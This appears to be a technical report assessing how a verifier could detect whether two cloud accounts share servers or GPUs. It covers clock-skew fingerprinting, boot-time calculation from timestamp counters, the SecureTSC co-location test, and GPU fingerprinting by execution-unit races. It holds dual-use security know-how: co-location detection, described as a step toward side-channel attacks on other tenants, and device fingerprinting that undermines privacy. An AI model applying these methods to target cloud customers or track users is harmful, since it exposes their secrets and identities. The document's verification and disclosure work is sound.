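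Most of these results come from uncorrected clocks or from timestamps that clock corrections did not affect. A machine running the Network Time Protocol (NTP) compares its clock with time servers regularly, estimates how fast or slow its crystal is, and adjusts the software clock to match. This removes most of the skew from the software clock but does not change the crystal. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which some data centres use when they need closer agreement, synchronises clocks more precisely and should leave even less skew.

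In 2005 TCP timestamps were an exception. Kohno and colleagues measured the same laptop with NTP on and off, under both Linux and Windows, and the skew of its TCP timestamps did not change. Polčák, Jirásek and Matoušek (2014), in *Comment on "Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting"*, confirmed that the original method worked but found that it no longer worked on Linux machines running NTP. Polčák and Franková add that NTP's corrections now also affect FreeBSD's TCP timestamps and the timestamps that ordinary programs insert.

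They monitored the link between their faculty and the rest of their university, and one afternoon they found 823 addresses sending TCP timestamps, 646 of them IPv4. The skews of 223 of those 646 addresses, or 34.5%, fell within 1 ppm of a single value. They attributed this clustering to NTP and concluded that skew estimates were not precise enough to identify devices uniquely, even in a moderately sized network.

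The worked example with 100 equal classes therefore understated how often hosts match by chance. If a third of the hosts in a data centre had practically the same skew, two hosts picked at random would both belong to that group about 12% of the time. A and B would then produce over 180,000 false matches even if they shared no hosts. The faculty's traffic came from phones, laptops and servers inside and outside the university, so its figures do not apply directly to a data centre. But professional administrators usually synchronise their servers, so the clustering there could well be worse.

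Synchronisation leaves some traces. NTP often corrects a clock by running it slightly fast or slow for a while, and someone who watches for long enough can see these episodes. Polčák and Franková used them to link the IPv4 and IPv6 addresses of a single computer, because the skew measured through both addresses changed at about the same moment. This method is unlikely to link two virtual machines on one host, because they run separate operating systems, and if each corrects its own clock, the episodes need not coincide.

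A program inside the machine can instead read the skew from a file. The software that runs NTP corrects the clock, which hides the skew from outsiders, but it also saves its estimate of the crystal's error so that it can start from a good value after a restart. On an ordinary server, reading this file would give the verifier the skew with almost no effort. On a virtual machine, the file describes only the clock that the hypervisor supplies, which the host may already have corrected. Whoever controls the machine can also edit the file.

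Packet timestamps have become less dependable for other reasons too. Windows clients do not send them by default, although Kohno and colleagues found a way to make them do so. Apple devices in Polčák and Franková's tests sent timestamps with apparent skews between about −5,200 and −1,000 ppm that varied too much to use. Current versions of Linux add a random constant to the timestamps of each connection, which hides how long the machine has been running. The constant does not change the slope, so the skew would still be measurable if NTP had not already removed it. If connections to a cloud customer's machines end at the provider's load balancer, the verifier will measure the load balancer's clock.

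### Virtual machines on one host

Kohno and colleagues also measured clock skew when one physical machine simulated many. They first set up honeyd, a program that imitates whole networks of computers to attract intruders, to simulate 200 machines, half running Linux and half running Windows. All 200 had TCP timestamps with a skew of about zero, and their system clocks all had about the same positive skew. The skews of 69 real computers had varied far more, so the researchers could be practically certain that a single machine was answering.

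A verifier of A and B would hope to find this pattern, but honeyd is one program that answers for every imitated machine, rather than 200 separate operating systems. The researchers then tested a setup closer to a cloud, with five copies of Linux running under VMware Workstation, a commercial hypervisor for desktop computers. The skews of these virtual machines were above 400 ppm and kept changing. Such readings would reveal that a machine is virtual, but an unstable skew is a poor fingerprint of its host. The test also did not show that virtual machines on the same host resemble each other more than virtual machines on different hosts.

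Wasek (2016), in *Cloud fingerprinting*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, directly tested whether clock skew reveals which virtual machines in a cloud are co-located. He captured the machines' normal TCP traffic and derived their skews from the timestamps, expecting co-located machines to have similar ones. He did not find the effect, but the results were inconclusive because packet delays were large and inconsistent, so they are weak evidence either way. Polčák and Franková's formula implies that long measurements can overcome erratic delays to some extent, so a later attempt might succeed.

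Even with perfect measurements, the result would depend on how the hypervisor supplies the time. If it passes on an uncorrected clock, such as the processor's timestamp counter, two virtual machines on one host should show the skew of the same crystal. If it supplies a clock that the host has already synchronised, or if each virtual machine runs NTP itself, both will have a skew close to zero. Virtual machines on every other well-run host in the building will too, so a match between A and B would not be evidence that they share hardware.

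### The host's crystal and the accelerator's

Kohno and colleagues, Murdoch, and Polčák and Franková measured the clocks of whole computers, and Wasek measured those of virtual machines. None measured the clock of a GPU or any other accelerator. At best, a match in skew shows that A and B used the same host, not that they shared any of its accelerators. If the operator moved an accelerator to another server, the measured skew would be the new server's.

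Murdoch suggests a way to measure a second crystal inside a computer. The sound card in a typical PC has its own crystal, separate from the one that drives the system clock. A program could record a fixed number of sound samples, time the recording with the system clock, and calculate the skew between the two crystals without using the network. He proposed this as a way for programs on the same machine to communicate secretly, and did not report testing it.

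A verifier could in principle do the same with an accelerator, by reading a counter on the chip and the host's clock at intervals and plotting the difference. It would first have to find out whether each accelerator has its own crystal. If one crystal on the server drives all eight, their skews would be identical and the measurement would again identify only the server. Even separate crystals might not vary more than those in ordinary computers. With four to six bits of identifying information, 10,000 accelerators would fall into groups of roughly 160 to 600 whose members the verifier could not tell apart. The measured skew would also depend on the host's crystal, so it would change whenever the accelerator moved to a new host. To avoid this, the verifier would have to measure the host's clock against an outside reference and correct for its skew.

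## Timestamp counters and boot times of cloud servers

Hundreds of servers in a data centre may have crystals that run at practically the same rate, but few of those servers will have started at the same moment. A program running on a server can sometimes work out when the server last started, to within a second or better. If programs in two accounts calculate the same start time, they are probably on the same host. The verifier has to run software in both accounts to compare start times, whereas it could measure clock skew from ordinary network traffic.

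Security researchers developed the method to study a threat to cloud customers. An attacker who shares a host with another customer may be able to infer that customer's secrets from how their programs compete for the processor. To do this, the attacker needs to know which machines share a host. The experiments used ordinary processors, not accelerators.

### Early tests on Amazon's cloud

The first co-location tests relied on network addresses. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) studied Amazon's EC2 service, where each host ran a management virtual machine that handled its customers' traffic. A customer who traced the route of an outgoing packet saw this machine's address as the first stop, so two customers who saw the same address were probably on the same host. Short round-trip times and internal addresses within seven of each other were weaker signs.

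To check the address test, the researchers tried to send five-bit messages between virtual machines through a shared hard disk. The sender either read heavily from the disk or left it alone, and the receiver timed its own reads. In three trials, 31 pairs of virtual machines had matching management addresses. The message arrived intact in 60 of the 62 directions. In each of the other two, one bit was wrong, but the same pair succeeded in the opposite direction. Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the address test had an effective false match rate of zero. But they tried the disk only on pairs that had already matched, so the experiment did not measure how many co-located pairs the address test missed.

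They also told providers that they could stop these tests by making the management machine ignore route tracing, randomizing internal addresses, and giving each account an isolated network. Providers have since removed most of these signals. Atya, Qian and colleagues, in *Malicious Co-Residency on the Cloud*, confirmed by experiment that many early tests no longer worked. According to Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, the network-based tests became obsolete when providers widely adopted virtual private clouds, which give each account a logically separate network. The addresses A and B see today would reveal nothing about their hosts.

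### Calculating when a host started

Zhao and colleagues avoided the network and used the processor's timestamp counter. On modern Intel and AMD processors, this counter starts at zero when the host boots and counts upward at a fixed rate, however busy the processor is. Ordinary programs can normally read it without special permission. If a program reads the count *tsc* at time T<sub>w</sub>, and the counter's frequency is f, the host started at

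T<sub>boot</sub> = T<sub>w</sub> − tsc/f.

For example, a count of 5.184 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 2 billion ticks a second means that the host started 30 days ago. Two readings from one host never give exactly the same start time, so the researchers round it, typically to the nearest second. Their fingerprint is this rounded time plus the processor model. The processor model would not help to tell the hosts of A and B apart, because they are all of one type.

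The difficulty is that the program does not know f exactly. The processor's model name gives a nominal frequency, such as 2.00 GHz, but the true frequency differs from it by a small constant amount. If the nominal frequency f<sub>r</sub> is too high by ε, then over a time ΔT<sub>w</sub> the calculated start time shifts by

ΔT<sub>boot</sub> = ΔT<sub>w</sub> × ε/f<sub>r</sub>.

With an error of 1 ppm, the calculated start time is 2.6 seconds wrong after 30 days of uptime. This matters when the verifier compares measurements taken days apart. If A and B measure a shared host at the same moment, both calculations contain the same error, so it does not affect the comparison.

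The researchers also tried measuring the true frequency by reading the counter twice, about 100 milliseconds apart. On most hosts, repeated estimates had a standard deviation below 100 Hz, which adds only about 0.13 seconds of uncertainty to the start time after 30 days at 2 GHz. But on 58 of 586 hosts, the standard deviation was between 10 kHz and a few MHz. Even 10 kHz amounts to 13 seconds over 30 days, so two programs on such a host could easily calculate different start times. The researchers therefore used the nominal frequency and accepted the drift.

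### Accuracy and lifetime on Google Cloud Run

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Google Cloud Run, a "serverless" service where customers supply programs and the provider decides where to run them. By default, Cloud Run isolated these programs in software containers without virtual hardware, so the programs could read the host's real counter. In each of three US data centres, the researchers ran 800 copies of a program at once and repeated this five times. They checked which copies actually shared a server by making them compete for the processor's random number generator.

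With start times rounded to between 0.1 and 1 second, the average accuracy score was 0.9999 out of 1. The score is the geometric mean of the share of matching pairs that were truly co-located and the share of co-located pairs that matched. At the default rounding of 1 second, 14 of the 15 runs had no errors. Much finer rounding gave a single host several fingerprints, while different hosts shared a fingerprint when the rounding was much coarser.

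These runs are too small to establish the false match rate that A and B require. In one data centre, a launch of 800 copies landed on 75 hosts, which form 2,775 pairs. By the rule of 3, an error-free result on that many pairs shows only that the false match rate is below about 0.1%. Among the 1.56 million pairs of hosts in A and B, a rate of 0.1% would produce more than 1,500 false matches. A survey of the largest data centre provides better evidence of distinctiveness, since it found 1,702 different fingerprints. But the researchers did not confirm that each was a separate host, and drift could have caused some hosts to be counted twice.

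One test measured how long a fingerprint lasts by recording boot times every hour for a week. In the 212 usable histories, the boot times drifted in almost perfectly straight lines. About 10% of fingerprints would change to a different rounded value within two days. A verifier could extend a fingerprint's lifetime by recording each host's boot time for a day or so, calculating its rate of drift, and predicting later measurements.

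The researchers also demonstrated successive sharing on a small scale on Cloud Run. They launched 800 copies, shut them down, waited 45 minutes and launched again, six times in all. Most of the fingerprints reappeared in each launch. Tests that detect competition for shared hardware could not have revealed this, because the earlier copies were no longer running. When the researchers launched from three different accounts, each account's copies mostly returned to that account's own set of hosts.

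### Virtual machines that hide the start time

The method fails on many virtual machines. When a hypervisor starts one, it typically saves the current value of the host's counter and subtracts it from every later reading. The count therefore appears to start at zero, and the formula gives the virtual machine's start time instead of the host's. If A and B rent their accelerators through such virtual machines, two virtual machines on the same host will generally give different start times.

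But subtracting a constant does not change the counter's rate. A Linux host measures the counter's true frequency while booting, and the widely used hypervisor KVM passes this frequency to its virtual machines for timekeeping. A tenant with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can read it. Zhao and colleagues used it as a fingerprint in Cloud Run's newer environment, which runs programs in lightweight virtual machines. The fingerprint is essentially clock skew in another form, but the Network Time Protocol does not correct it.

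Linux measures the counter's frequency only to the nearest 1 kHz, which is 0.5 ppm of a 2 GHz counter. On average, two hosts shared each value, and only 48% of pairs with matching values were on the same host. Two hosts per value would produce about that share, since ten copies on each host would form 190 matching pairs, of which 90 are on the same host. The test never missed a co-located pair, because each host measures its frequency once per boot and gives every virtual machine the same number.

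If each launch again covered about 75 hosts, two hosts sharing each frequency value would imply a false match rate of roughly 1 to 2%. At that rate, comparing two separate clusters of 1,250 hosts would produce 16,000 to 31,000 false matches. If the clusters shared all their hosts, that would add only 1,250 true matches. The frequency is therefore useful mainly for ruling out matches. Timing the counter for hours might give a finer value, but Murdoch measured a temperature effect of about 0.3 ppm on desktop computers, which is already more than half of a 1 kHz step.

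Providers can also hide the frequency. Modern processors can multiply the counter by a chosen factor before a virtual machine reads it, with no loss of speed, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that providers use this feature. Protecting containers slows programs that read the counter, because the operating system has to intercept every reading. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that write latency in the Cassandra database fell by 43% on EC2 after a switch from an intercepted clock to the timestamp counter. Google classed their findings as an abuse risk and referred the findings to its Trust & Safety team.

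### A counter that the hypervisor cannot change

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the cloud provider cannot read it. Its owner may also need to know the time without trusting the provider, which requires a timestamp counter that the hypervisor cannot alter. AMD therefore added SecureTSC to recent server processors. With SecureTSC, the hypervisor chooses the counter's frequency when it launches the virtual machine but cannot change the count or the frequency afterwards. Intel has an equivalent feature.

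Juffinger, Neela and Gruss found in *Not So Secure TSC* that SecureTSC has the side effect of letting a virtual machine calculate how long its host has been running. The virtual machine can look up the counter's frequency and any offset the processor adds to the count, then subtract the offset and divide by the frequency. In their experiments the offset was always zero, which they attribute to unfinished firmware. The calculation would give a verifier a start time for the host that the hypervisor cannot adjust while the virtual machine is running.

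Their test uses a central server to compare the counts. Virtual machine A reads its counter and sends the value t<sub>1,A</sub> to the server, which notes the value of its own counter, t<sub>A,C</sub>, on arrival. When the acknowledgement comes back, A reads its counter again and sends this second value, t<sub>2,A</sub>. If the network delay is the same in both directions, the average of the two values is A's count at the moment its message reached the server. The server then calculates a normalised timestamp,

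n(A) = ((t<sub>1,A</sub> + t<sub>2,A</sub>)/2 − o<sub>A</sub>) + (f<sub>A</sub>/f<sub>C</sub>) × (t<sub>C</sub> − t<sub>A,C</sub>),

where o<sub>A</sub> is the offset, f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>C</sub> are the frequencies of the two counters, and t<sub>C</sub> is the server's current count. The first part is the count when the message arrived, and the second brings it up to the present. The server judges A and B to be co-located if

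|n(A) − n(B)| < ε,

for a chosen threshold ε. It can sort the timestamps of hundreds of virtual machines and compare only neighbours in the list, so it does not have to test every pair.

This formula gives n(A) in ticks of A's own counter. That was sufficient for the experiment because every virtual machine ran at 2 GHz. But a hypervisor can give two virtual machines on one host different frequencies, and their tick counts would then differ. A verifier should divide each timestamp by its virtual machine's frequency and compare uptimes in seconds.

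Juffinger and colleagues ran 16 confidential virtual machines on one server with an AMD Epyc 7313P processor. They tried 17 thresholds from 8 microseconds to 0.5 seconds, with 100 runs at each threshold on a quiet network and 100 on a busy one. At a threshold of 0.13 seconds, they detected all the co-located machines under both conditions, though their introduction gives a success rate above 99.56%. The threshold has to be this wide because processor cores start their counters at slightly different moments. The largest difference they found was 2<sup>28</sup> ticks, or 0.13 seconds at 2 GHz. In places the paper gives the threshold as 0.13 milliseconds, but the tick count and the paper's calculations show that the unit should be seconds.

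Because all 16 machines were on one server, the 3,400 runs measured only how often the test misses a co-located pair. The researchers report that the test also gave the right answer for machines on different hosts, but they do not say how many they tried. They could not test a public cloud because neither Google nor Amazon supported SecureTSC at the time, so they calculated the false match rate instead of measuring it.

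### How often two hosts start together

The calculation assumes that N hosts start at random moments over a period T. Any two of them start within ε seconds of each other with a probability of about 2ε/T. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of false matches is approximately

N²ε/T.

For ε = 0.13 seconds and T = one year, this gives 0.41 false matches among 10,000 hosts and 10.3 among 50,000. Juffinger and colleagues get 0.42 and 10.6 because they entered a year as 356 days. One line of their printed working also doubles the rate of start-ups, but the published results do not contain that error.

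By the same reasoning, comparing all 1.56 million pairs of hosts would produce only about 0.01 false matches if A and B used separate clusters, and 1,250 true matches if they shared all their hosts. Start times would then be far better evidence than clock skew.

The weak point is the assumption that hosts start at random over a year. Operators restart many servers together after a power failure or a software update, and may well restart an entire cluster before handing it to a new customer. The false match rate rises steeply if both clusters start within the same short period:

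| Period in which all the hosts started | Chance that two different hosts match | False matches expected between separate clusters of 1,250 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 120 million | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
| One day | 1 in 330,000 | 5 |
| One hour | 1 in 14,000 | 110 |
| One minute | 1 in 230 | 6,800 |

Even if every host started within the same hour, the verifier could still distinguish 110 matches from the roughly 1,360 that full sharing would produce. If every host started within the same minute, false matches would outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

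Juffinger and colleagues point out that data centres usually start servers in sequence to avoid a surge in power demand. This gives the servers within a cluster different start times. Two clusters could still have start times that match host for host if their halls come back on at the same moment and follow the same timetable.

The verifier can at least tell from the start times when false matches are likely. They should be negligible if A's hosts started on scattered days over several months, and none should occur if A's hosts all started one Tuesday morning and B's all started the following Thursday. False matches are harder to rule out when both clusters went through the same restart. The verifier could then estimate the false match rate for that restart from A's own 780,000 or so pairs of hosts, as it could with chips.

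### Concurrent sharing and the accelerators in a host

To test for concurrent sharing, the verifier should measure both accounts within a few minutes of each other. It must first establish that the programs are reading the host's own counter, or can recover its value, as with SecureTSC, because otherwise different start times are not evidence of different hosts. If they are, a mismatch well beyond the threshold is strong evidence that the two machines are on different hosts. An accelerator normally sits in one host at a time, so machines on different hosts normally do not share accelerators.

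A match shows that A and B have machines on the same host, and whether they also share accelerators depends on how many each has. Suppose the host contains g accelerators, and A's machine uses a of them and B's uses b. The number they share must be at least

a + b − g.

On a host with eight GPUs, two machines with four GPUs each need not share any, a machine with eight and a machine with four must share four, and two machines with eight must share all eight. If all 1,250 of A's eight-GPU machines matched eight-GPU machines in B, the verifier would have a good argument that the accounts were using the same 10,000 accelerators, even though it had not measured any of them.

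The argument depends on knowing a, b and g. The bills list a and b, but a bill for a whole accelerator does not prove that the customer received one. A virtual machine's list of GPUs comes through the hypervisor, so the verifier would want evidence that eight separate chips were doing work. The verifier would also need an inspection or a reliable specification of the server to determine g.

The tenant of a bare metal server can usually read the real timestamp counter, since there is no hypervisor to alter it. But such a server has one customer at a time, so two accounts should never match on it while both are renting. The method would be more useful for detecting that two accounts rented the same server one after the other, provided that nobody restarted it in between.

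### Successive sharing and restarts

A restart sets the counter back to zero and erases the fingerprint. If A uses its 1,250 hosts for 90 days and the operator restarts all of them when handing them over to B, A and B will have no start times in common, although they used the same accelerators. A lack of matches is therefore much weaker evidence against successive sharing than against concurrent sharing.

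The dates still allow the verifier to rule out some hosts. Suppose it measures all of A's hosts on 31 March and all of B's on 2 April, and one of B's hosts has been running since February. If that host had belonged to A on 31 March, its start time would be on A's list. If the start time is not on the list, the host was not A's that day. This method cannot rule out a host that started on 1 April, because that host could have belonged to anyone before then.

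Matches are more informative. If 1,000 of B's start times also appear in A's records, those hosts passed from A to B without a restart. Replacing an accelerator usually requires switching off the host, so these hosts probably still contain the same accelerators.

The verifier should measure A as late as possible and B as early as possible, because the calculated start times drift. If the assumed frequency is wrong by 10 ppm, the start time moves by 0.13 seconds in 3.6 hours, which reaches the threshold that Juffinger and colleagues recommend. Correcting for each host's measured drift would allow a longer gap between the two measurements.

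The counter's true frequency might help to recognise a host after a restart, because the crystal remains the same. But Linux measures the frequency again at each boot, and a small change in temperature could alter the recorded value. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether hosts keep the same value after restarting. Even if they do, many hosts share the same value, so a match would be weak evidence on its own.

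### Placement by the provider

Two accounts with unconnected owners can share hosts, because the provider decides where their programs run. Zhao and colleagues used one of their accounts as an attacker and two others as targets. In three data centres, they ran 4,800 copies of the attacker's programs without trying to influence placement. In four of the six combinations of target and data centre, the attacker and target shared no hosts. In the other two, an average of 100% and 81% of the target's copies shared hosts with the attacker, because Cloud Run happened to place both accounts' programs on similar sets of hosts. When the attacker launched programs repeatedly at ten-minute intervals to make Cloud Run spread them more widely, it shared hosts with between 61% and 100% of the target's copies in every combination.

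*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) applied the same start-time fingerprint to another provider's serverless service, Microsoft's Azure Functions. The attacker deployed 64 applications, which ran on 230 machines on average, and shared a machine with the target in all five attempts. All the Azure experiments cost less than $25. The study identified shared machines by the fingerprint alone, so it adds no independent evidence of the method's accuracy.

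Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip to make such attacks harder. It places a customer's program on a server that the customer already uses, if there is room, and otherwise on the server with the fewest different customers. In a simulation with 100 servers and 50 attackers, the attack success rate was 31% under Double-Dip and 100% under a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's. Microsoft did not regard the findings as a vulnerability and said it already had defences against attacks through shared hardware. If providers kept customers apart in this way, a match between two accounts would be better evidence that they are connected.

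These overlap figures come from small programs, many of which typically run on the same host. In the Cloud Run tests, most hosts held 10 or 11 copies. Customers who rent accelerators for large training runs usually take whole hosts, so unrelated accounts should rarely share a host at the same time, though they could still receive the same host one after the other.

### The fixes proposed to AMD

A confidential virtual machine needs to measure the time since its last reading, but it does not need its host's start time. Juffinger and colleagues therefore propose that AMD keep the offset secret. A security processor built into the chip would control the offset and hold it in memory that neither the hypervisor nor the virtual machine could read. The counter would still be a trustworthy clock, but nobody could use it to calculate when the host started.

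They also propose hiding either the frequency that the hypervisor requested or the factor used to produce it, because anyone who knows both can calculate the host's true frequency. Hypervisors could also choose a random frequency for each virtual machine. If a virtual machine moved to another host, the security processor would have to update the offset, which the virtual machine currently does itself.

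The researchers reported the problem to AMD in March 2024 and demonstrated their test the following month. AMD acknowledged the findings but concluded that co-location detection is not among the threats SecureTSC is meant to prevent. If AMD adopts the proposal, customers will be better protected from one another, but a verifier will no longer be able to read start times in the virtual machines where the hypervisor has the least control over those times.

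## Fingerprints of individual GPUs

Start times and clock skew identify the host, so a verifier who relies on them can only infer which accelerators A and B used. The inference fails if the operator restarts the hosts between customers or moves accelerators to other servers. A fingerprint of the accelerator itself could avoid both problems. Most methods for this come from web privacy research, where the concern is that a website could recognise visitors by their graphics chips. Tee and Happel adapted one of these methods to data-centre GPUs.

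### How small differences form a pattern

A GPU's execution units (streaming multiprocessors, on NVIDIA's chips) differ slightly in speed because of manufacturing variation. They also sit at different distances from the parts of the chip they share. *DGNA*, by Liu, Chen and Carlson, describes access to a GPU's second-level cache and main memory as non-uniform, meaning that access time depends on where the unit and the data are.

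Much of this unevenness reveals only the chip's model, because the layout is broadly the same on every chip of that model. Suppose four units on each of two chips fetch the same piece of data. They take 100, 104, 109 and 103 nanoseconds on the first chip, and 100, 106, 107 and 103 on the second. The averages, 100, 105, 108 and 103, reflect the shared layout. The first chip differs from these averages by 0, −1, +1 and 0 nanoseconds, and the second by 0, +1, −1 and 0. These differences distinguish the two chips.

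The pattern of speeds across a chip's many units is much more informative than the speed of the whole chip. Identical GPUs in a cluster do not all finish the same job at the same time, but many would be too similar in speed to tell apart. If their speeds were spread evenly over a range of 10% and a verifier could measure each to within 0.1%, the verifier could sort them into 100 classes, about as many as an optimistic estimate for clock skew. With 10,000 chips, each class would contain 100 on average. A chip's speed also depends on its cooling and power supply, so moving it to another rack could put it in a different class. The pattern should be less sensitive to such changes, because if the whole chip runs 1% slower, every unit takes 1% longer and their ranking stays the same.

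### Stalling one unit at a time

DrawnApart, a method by Laor and colleagues, runs inside a web page through WebGL, the interface pages use to draw 3D graphics. WebGL does not let a page choose an execution unit or time it directly, so the researchers devised a workaround.

The page has the GPU draw a set of points, for example 16, all at once. The graphics software assigns the points to the execution units in a mostly predictable order. The program immediately returns a fixed position for 15 of the points, but for the remaining point it first completes a long calculation, which the researchers call a stall function. The drawing finishes only when the slowest unit does, so the total time is effectively the time the stalled unit took. The page then stalls a different point and draws again, until it has covered all 16. The list of times is called a trace. In one example, the researchers timed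 each of the 16 points 11 times, which gave a trace of 176 numbers.

A faster version stalls every possible combination of points (2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, for ten points). It also captures how units interfere with one another. Some functions, such as the hyperbolic sine, may use specialised circuits that several units share, and the researchers suspect that competition for these circuits makes chips easier to tell apart.

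They tested 88 devices of nine types in the laboratory. For each type, a machine-learning classifier studied labelled traces from every device and then had to say which device had produced a new trace:

| Graphics chip | Devices | Accuracy of guessing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| Intel UHD Graphics 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% |
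| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| Mali-G71 | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Mali-G72 | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Mali-G76 | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Mali-G77 | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% |

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a verifier should expect, because the researchers tried several timing methods and stall functions and the table gives only the best result for each chip. The classifier also needed about 500 traces from each device to approach its best accuracy, which takes about 17 minutes per device at roughly two seconds a trace.

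The GTX 1650 is the most relevant chip in the table because it is the only discrete NVIDIA graphics card. Accuracy on it was 95.8% when the GPU's own timer measured the drawing and 70.0% when the CPU did. But on the Intel UHD 630, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy.

The best evidence that DrawnApart measures the chip rather than something else about the computer comes from a test in which Laor and colleagues swapped parts between two of the computers with Intel HD 2500 graphics. When they exchanged the hard drives, the classifier still recognised each computer correctly. When they put the drives back and exchanged the processors, which contain the graphics units, its labels moved with the processors. The test involved only two computers, and it does not show whether the graphics unit or the main processor produces the pattern, because both are on the same chip. The researchers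 did not report a similar exchange of GTX 1650 cards, which would have been closer to moving an accelerator between servers.

Outside the laboratory, 2,550 volunteers' devices sent in 370,392 fingerprints over seven months. Because new devices kept appearing, the researchers trained a neural network to turn each trace into a point in an abstract space, where traces from one device should lie close together. They could then recognise a device without training the network on it. Traces less than 0.65 apart were almost certainly from the same device. But the researchers warned that a small percentage of different devices also had low distances between their traces, so distance alone might link too many devices. Falsely matching even 0.1% of the 100 million pairs of chips in A and B would produce 100,000 errors.

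### Racing for a shared counter

DrawnApart is slow because it has to draw pictures and time them. Laor and colleagues also built a prototype that makes the execution units compete for a lock, which only one can hold at a time, and records the order in which they get it. The prototype reached 98% accuracy on the Intel HD 2500 computers in 150 milliseconds, while the drawing method took about eight seconds. However, it used a web interface that browser makers later abandoned.

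*LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) developed the idea using WebGPU, a newer interface that lets web pages use the GPU for general calculations. Its program starts a set of threads, which are small sequences of instructions that the GPU runs in parallel. Each thread repeatedly tries to take a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. If it succeeds, it adds one to a shared counter and writes the new value in its own place in a list. If it fails, it tries again in its next turn. The finished list shows the order in which the threads got the lock.

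This method does not need a timer. Browsers deliberately blur their clocks to prevent timing attacks, which affects DrawnApart. In a 2026 extended version of their study, Laor and colleagues simulated stronger blurring on the 23 Intel HD 4600 computers. Accuracy fell from 63.5% with random errors of up to 100 microseconds to 37.6% with errors of up to 300 microseconds. An operator's hypervisor can also alter some of the clocks that a tenant reads, so a verifier of A and B has a similar reason to prefer a race.

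Laor and Oren compared the race with DrawnApart on six identical computers with GTX 1650 cards and on four Samsung phones. On the computers, the race was 16 times faster, and it was 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome and 1.2 times as accurate in Brave. On the phones, it was 310 times faster and 1.8 times as accurate, but the accuracy comparison is uneven because they had time to collect only 62 DrawnApart traces, compared with 750 for the race.

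The absolute results are less impressive. The researchers plotted accuracy on a scale that ends at 60%, which implies that DrawnApart identified the right computer in Chrome about 40% of the time or less. Random guessing among the six computers would be right 17% of the time. In the earlier study, DrawnApart had picked the right computer out of ten with the same processor and graphics card 70% to 96% of the time. The browser version, the timer and the amount of training data could all have contributed to the difference. A verifier could not assume that accuracy measured in one setup would hold in another.

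*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) presents AtomicIncrement, a method that removes the lock. Threads read and increase a shared counter in a single "atomic" operation, which the hardware completes for one thread before starting it for the next. No two threads can get the same number, so the numbers show the order in which the threads reached the counter. A classifier identified the right device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy. In a further analysis of more than two million fingerprints, accuracy remained stable under various device conditions.

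Random guessing among 500 devices would be right 0.2% of the time, so AtomicIncrement captures a lot of information about the device. But if the 500 devices include many GPU models, the classifier could get most of its accuracy by recognising the model. That wouldn't help with A and B, where all the accelerators are the same model.

### Tee and Happel's program

Tee and Happel started from AtomicIncrement and changed it to reduce noise and to accept a seed, a number that sets the details of the race. Their program works as follows:

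1. It runs a warm-up, presumably to bring the chip's clocks and caches into a steady state.
2. It starts the same code on all the streaming multiprocessors and begins a series of rounds.
3. In each round, a pseudorandom number generator started with the seed picks one thread on each multiprocessor. Only that thread takes part, so threads on the same multiprocessor do not race each other.
4. The chosen thread waits for a delay that also depends on the seed. The delays differ between multiprocessors and between rounds.
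5. The thread then reads the shared counter, adds one to it in a single atomic operation, and stores the number it read.
6. At regular intervals, the program makes the whole GPU synchronise, which perturbs the results further.
7. At the end, it joins the numbers from all the multiprocessors into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

In a simplified example, three multiprocessors, X, Y and Z, share a counter that starts at zero. With a certain seed, the delays make Y and Z reach the counter at almost the same moment, shortly after X. On one chip, Y arrives slightly before Z, so X, Y and Z read 0, 1 and 2. On another chip, Y's path to the counter is a little slower, so they read 0, 2 and 1. The distance between these two fingerprints, by the method Tee and Happel use, is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

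The example also shows why the fingerprints are noisy. If the seed gave Y a much longer delay than Z, Z would win on every chip and the round could not distinguish them. Only rounds with close finishes can distinguish chips, but the order in a close finish may also change between runs on the same chip. The program needs many rounds so that consistent differences between chips stand out from these random changes.

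Each challenge uses a new seed so that an operator can't record a GPU's fingerprint once and send back the recording whenever the verifier asks. The seed changes which threads run, how long they are delayed, and which multiprocessors finish at nearly the same time. Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on each of eight GPUs and found that fingerprints made with different seeds were clearly distinct. This shows that a recording for one seed will not pass for another, but not whether an operator could calculate the answer to a new seed.

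Enrolment is slow because the verifier can only check answers to seeds it has already tried on that chip. Tee and Happel used eight enrolment runs per seed, which took about 23 seconds, so preparing 1,000 challenges would occupy each accelerator for more than six hours. Comparing A directly with B avoids this delay, because the verifier can send the same new seed to both accounts.

Nobody knows exactly what physical differences the fingerprint measures. GPU makers do not publish enough about their chips for anyone to predict the outcome of such a race, and Tee and Happel say they improved the program by trial and error. The pattern of disabled multiprocessors could account for part of the fingerprint. If so, that part should be very durable, because the pattern does not change with heat or age.

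### The test on rented H200s

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud provider vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they enrolled eight of the ten runs and used the other two as tests, averaging over the different ways of dividing the runs. They matched each test fingerprint to its nearest neighbour among the 192 enrolled fingerprints for the same seed, eight from each GPU.

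The nearest neighbour came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Most fingerprints from one GPU were similar, but a few differed a great deal. To reduce the effect of these outliers, Tee and Happel also tried using two test runs together and keeping the closer match, which gave 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%). Unlike the browser studies, which trained classifiers on labelled examples, they used only the distance between lists, so their result cannot come from a classifier that has learned an accidental feature of the data.

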